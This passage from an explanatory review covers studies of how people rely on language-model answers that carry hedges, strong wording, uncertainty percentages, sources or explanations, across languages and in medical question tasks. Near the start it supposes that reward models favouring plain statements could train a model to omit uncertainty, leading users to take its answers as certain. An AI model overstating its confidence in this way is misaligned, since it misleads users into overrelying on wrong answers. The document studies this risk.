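Read this way, the gap of 5.9 between plain statements and hedges means a plain reply would win more than 99% of comparisons.

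The bias in the human ratings was far smaller. In the datasets used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Strengtheners were also slightly less common in chosen texts (2.72% against 2.95%), so the raters mildly preferred text with neither kind of phrase, rather than text that expressed certainty.

Even this small difference may reflect the quality of the answers rather than the hedges, because unsure writers may also give worse answers and the comparison did not control for quality. The reward model's large penalty is harder to dismiss, but it was measured on short stock phrases about capitals, which may be unlike most of the model's training text.

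If reward models do favor plain statements, RLHF could increase reliance by training a model to leave out expressions of uncertainty. People would read the plain statements as certain, even without explicit claims of confidence.

### How the same phrase changes with its surroundings

How often people rely on a particular phrase also depends on what else a system writes. In *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a similar trivia game with two AI agents. Both agents used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but one mixed them with strengtheners and the other with hedges. Participants relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time when they came from the agent that used strengtheners and 57% when they came from the agent that used hedges.

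A plausible explanation is that people judge a phrase by contrast with the agent's usual wording. "I'm pretty sure" sounds like a warning from an agent that usually writes "I'm certain", but it is the strongest endorsement available from one that usually writes "I'm not sure". Contrast may also have affected how participants in the first game read plain statements, which they saw among many explicit hedges.

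Subject matter had an effect of similar size. In another experiment, participants relied on strengtheners 90% of the time for college mathematics and 83% for law. They relied on hedges 15% of the time for mathematics and 7% for law. Participants never saw an answer in these experiments either, so the differences came from their expectations about the agent or the subject.

### Reliance in other languages

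In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompts included examples of confident and doubtful answers. People who reported at least advanced proficiency in the language classified the wording of GPT-4o's replies as strong, moderate or weak. For the reliance experiment, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, again with only the beginning of each reply.

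Rathi and colleagues estimated what they call overreliance risk by multiplying how often people relied on strong wording by how often answers with strong wording were wrong.

| GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Answers with strong wording were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

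Across languages, people relied on strong wording 65.42% of the time, and 15.22% of GPT-4o's answers with strong wording were wrong:

$$0.6542\times0.1522\approx0.10$$

The error rate in this calculation appears to include Mandarin, which was not part of the reliance experiment. The four risks in the table average 9.4%.

The result applies only to answers with strong wording, so it does not mean that people will accept a wrong answer from GPT-4o one time in ten overall. Multiplying the two rates is also valid only if people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. This had to be true in the experiment because participants saw no answers, but real users will recognize some errors, which lowers the risk.

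GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, with weak wording in 59% of its Japanese phrases, but the estimated risk of overreliance was 1.6 times as high in Japanese. Compared with English, people relied on strongly worded answers 1.19 times as often, and those answers were wrong 1.32 times as often. The model's errors therefore contributed more to the higher risk than readers' behavior did.

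More hedging could not have lowered this figure, because the calculation leaves hedged answers out. A measure of the risk across all answers would add up every kind of wording *w*, weighted by how often the model uses it:

$$\text{total risk}=\sum_w P(w)\,P(\text{rely}\mid w)\,P(\text{wrong}\mid w)$$

A model that hedges more often changes the weights *P(w)*, which could reduce the total. This would probably help less in Japanese than in English, because people also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese. A hedge is a weaker sign of doubt where people normally hedge to be polite.

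The total would also have to include plain statements, which have no phrase of certainty or doubt. GPT-4o included such a phrase in only 29% of its English answers, even with examples to copy, and Rathi and colleagues excluded the rest from their analysis of its wording.

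## Studies in which people answer questions with a model's help

In the exam experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, better judgments about when to doubt the model did not lead to better answers, because participants had only their own knowledge to fall back on. In a preregistered experiment reported in *I’m Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), participants could use any resource, including web search. The 404 participants, all in the United States, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. The researchers chose questions that most people could not answer from memory and that search engines did not answer directly.

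One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers selected the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong. One of these three groups, the control group, saw the answers unhedged. The other two saw hedges on a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

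| | Unhedged | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right when the AI was right | 88.5% | about 91% | about 89% | 77.9% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | about 48% | about 40% | 64.7% |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Said they used their own web search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
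| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

These are estimates from separate statistical models, so the rows don't add up exactly. The figures marked "about" are averages of each group's results for hedged and unhedged answers.

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") raised accuracy by 8.9 points over the control group, a statistically significant difference. The four-point gain from impersonal hedges ("It's not clear") was not significant. The difference between the two kinds of hedge was not significant either, so the experiment does not establish that first-person hedges work better.

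People who saw first-person hedges still often relied on the AI too much. They accepted 73% of the hedged answers, and when the AI was wrong, they ended up with the wrong answer about half the time, compared with 35% for people without AI. In the trivia game of Zhou and colleagues, where people saw the hedge but not the answer, only 4% relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's". People seem to discount much of the doubt expressed at the start of an answer when the answer is complete and fluent.

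The group without AI was the most accurate and took less time per question than the control group (1.57 minutes against 2.13). These results mostly reflect the fact that the AI was wrong half the time.

### Why random hedges raised accuracy

Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges without regard to whether an answer was correct, so the hedges couldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. They did make people more cautious, and caution helped in this setting because the AI was right half the time, while people who did their own research were right about three quarters of the time.

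Participants checked more when they saw a hedge. In the first-person group, they said they had used their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. The share who said they had used the AI's answer fell from 73.2% without a hedge to 57.4% with one.

But much of this group's improvement came on answers with no hedge. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, the first-person group got 43.6% right, compared with 33.0% in the control group. When the AI was wrong and hedged, the first-person group got 52.0% right. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers apparently made people warier of all of them. Impersonal hedges did not have this effect. The group that saw them got 32.8% right when a wrong answer was unhedged and 48.0% when it was hedged.

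Participants' accounts suggest a reason. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. People who blame the system have reason to doubt all its answers, rather than just the one it was unsure about. This would also fit the first-person group's lower willingness to use the system. That lower willingness gives a company some reason to avoid the wording that helped users most.

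This explanation is tentative because it rests on exploratory breakdowns of groups of fewer than 100 people. There is also a small confound because the hedges replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of each answer, so people may have been reacting partly to the loss of a direct reply.

### When hedging would lower accuracy

Random hedges help only if the system is wrong often enough. Suppose the system is right on a share *q* of questions, and a hedge lowers people's accuracy by *d* points when the answer is right and raises it by *g* points when the answer is wrong. The average change is

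$$g(1-q)-dq,\quad\text{which is negative when}\quad q>\frac{g}{g+d}$$

The comparison of hedged and unhedged answers within each group supplies rough values.

| | Loss on right answers | Gain on wrong answers | Hedging lowers accuracy if the AI is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% to 89.2% (3.0 points) | 43.6% to 52.0% (8.4 points) | 74% of the time |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% to 83.1% (11.7 points) | 32.8% to 48.0% (15.2 points) | 57% of the time |

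This calculation is only an illustration, because its inputs are exploratory estimates and small changes in them move the threshold. If the loss from first-person hedges were 3.7 points instead of 3.0, the threshold would drop to 69%. The calculation also leaves out the general wariness that first-person hedges seemed to produce. People who saw first-person hedges did no worse than the control group on the questions the AI got right, so that comparison gives no threshold.

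I would not expect that last result to hold for a much better system.

 Users who kept finding hedged answers to be right would probably learn to ignore the hedges.

Compared with having no AI, unhedged answers raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 31.7 points when it was wrong. Given these effects, people would do better on questions like these with the AI than with independent research only if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time.

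A system that is right nine times in ten is above all of these thresholds, so hedging its answers at random would probably do more harm than good. To help, the hedges would have to fall mainly on the wrong answers.

### Showing the model's own uncertainty

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* used a similar design, but the uncertainty came from the model. The 192 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with the help of fixed answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. They could open links or search the web inside the interface. A baseline group of 48 saw no uncertainty. Three more groups of 48 saw one of the following:

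- a single percentage for the whole answer, which the model had stated when prompted
- a diagram of the argument, with a percentage for each step
- red highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability

None of these displays improved accuracy. The baseline group got 65.7% right, and the others got 61.7%, 64.6% and 64.8%, with no significant differences.

Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so accuracy stayed about the same. People may have assumed the unhighlighted words had been confirmed, although a word's probability partly reflects how predictable the phrasing is.

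The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the baseline group, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain because a separate analysis in the same paper puts the diagram group's rate at only 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones. People who saw the diagram checked less even though they were less confident in their own final answers than the baseline group, perhaps because inspecting the diagram felt like checking.

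The result for the single percentage is the most discouraging, because the percentages were informative. The four wrong answers had uncertainty scores of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the four right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. The wrong answer had the higher score in 11 of the 12 possible pairings of a wrong answer with one of these three right ones. Someone who reversed every answer marked above 50% would have gotten five of these seven questions right. Participants shown the single percentage accepted 55% of the wrong answers, slightly more than the baseline group's 52%.

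The presentation of the uncertainty estimates may explain why accuracy did not improve. The percentage appeared below one or two paragraphs of confident argument, and some participants complained that they did not know how the system had arrived at it. The researchers suggest overconfident estimates as one possible reason, but that is less plausible, since three of the four wrong answers came with a warning that they were more likely wrong than right.

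### Why the two medical studies differ

The 2026 participants had less overreliance to correct. Without an uncertainty display, they accepted 52% of the wrong answers, compared with 67% in the control group of the 2024 experiment. The 2026 study required participants to have a degree and experience with language models, and many wrote that they checked answers because they already knew AI makes mistakes.

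Checking may also have helped them less. The baseline group clicked links on more than half of the questions and still got a third of its final answers wrong. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but scored 50%. The study had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether web search alone would have done better, as it did in 2024.

The signals also differed. "I'm not sure" at the start of an answer is easy to notice and understand, while readers have to interpret percentages and red shading. Sample size is a weaker explanation because, although the study could easily have missed a gain of a few points with 48 people per group, all three estimates were below the baseline.

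The studies differ in all these ways at once, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered. Neither tested the obvious combination, a plain first-person hedge on the answers the model was least sure of.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Features of an answer other than hedges could also make people check it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people that varied whether answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Participants could open Theta's links but were told not to run their own searches. The last column below shows participants' accuracy averaged over Theta's right and wrong answers.

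| Theta's response | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources worked as a good uncertainty signal should, raising acceptance of right answers by six points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by ten.

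They did so even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Final answers were right 60.1% of the time when people clicked on a source and 49.2% when they had sources but did not click. People chose for themselves whether to click, so some of that gap may reflect differences between those who clicked and those who didn't. The sources in this experiment were real and relevant, and chatbot users can't assume that theirs will be.

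Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally and in only three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. Still, people usually accepted these answers, even though a visible contradiction is much stronger evidence of a problem than a hedge.

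Questioning the model further did not help much. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them repeat the tasks using follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT how confident it was or why it might be wrong. People kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

### How much doubt to express, and where

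In an experiment published in 2025, Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with advice from a language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty produced the best results for trust, satisfaction and performance, whether the model's accuracy was high or low. It may have kept people engaged with the advice without leading them to defer to it. It probably didn't help mainly by indicating how good the advice was, because low uncertainty should then have worked best for accurate advice and high uncertainty for inaccurate advice. Players had nothing to look up, so the experiment can't show whether medium uncertainty prompts people to check a model's advice.

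Readers of a long answer also need to know which parts are doubtful. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that picks out uncertain passages, ranks them by how much they deserve attention, and adds context and suggested next steps to each. In a study, 18 people checked long answers on a limited budget, using both U-Lens and ordinary confidence cues. With U-Lens, they checked more efficiently, divided their effort better and reported a lower workload. The sample is small, but the tool addresses a problem seen in the medical studies, where people who noticed a warning still had to work out what to check and how.
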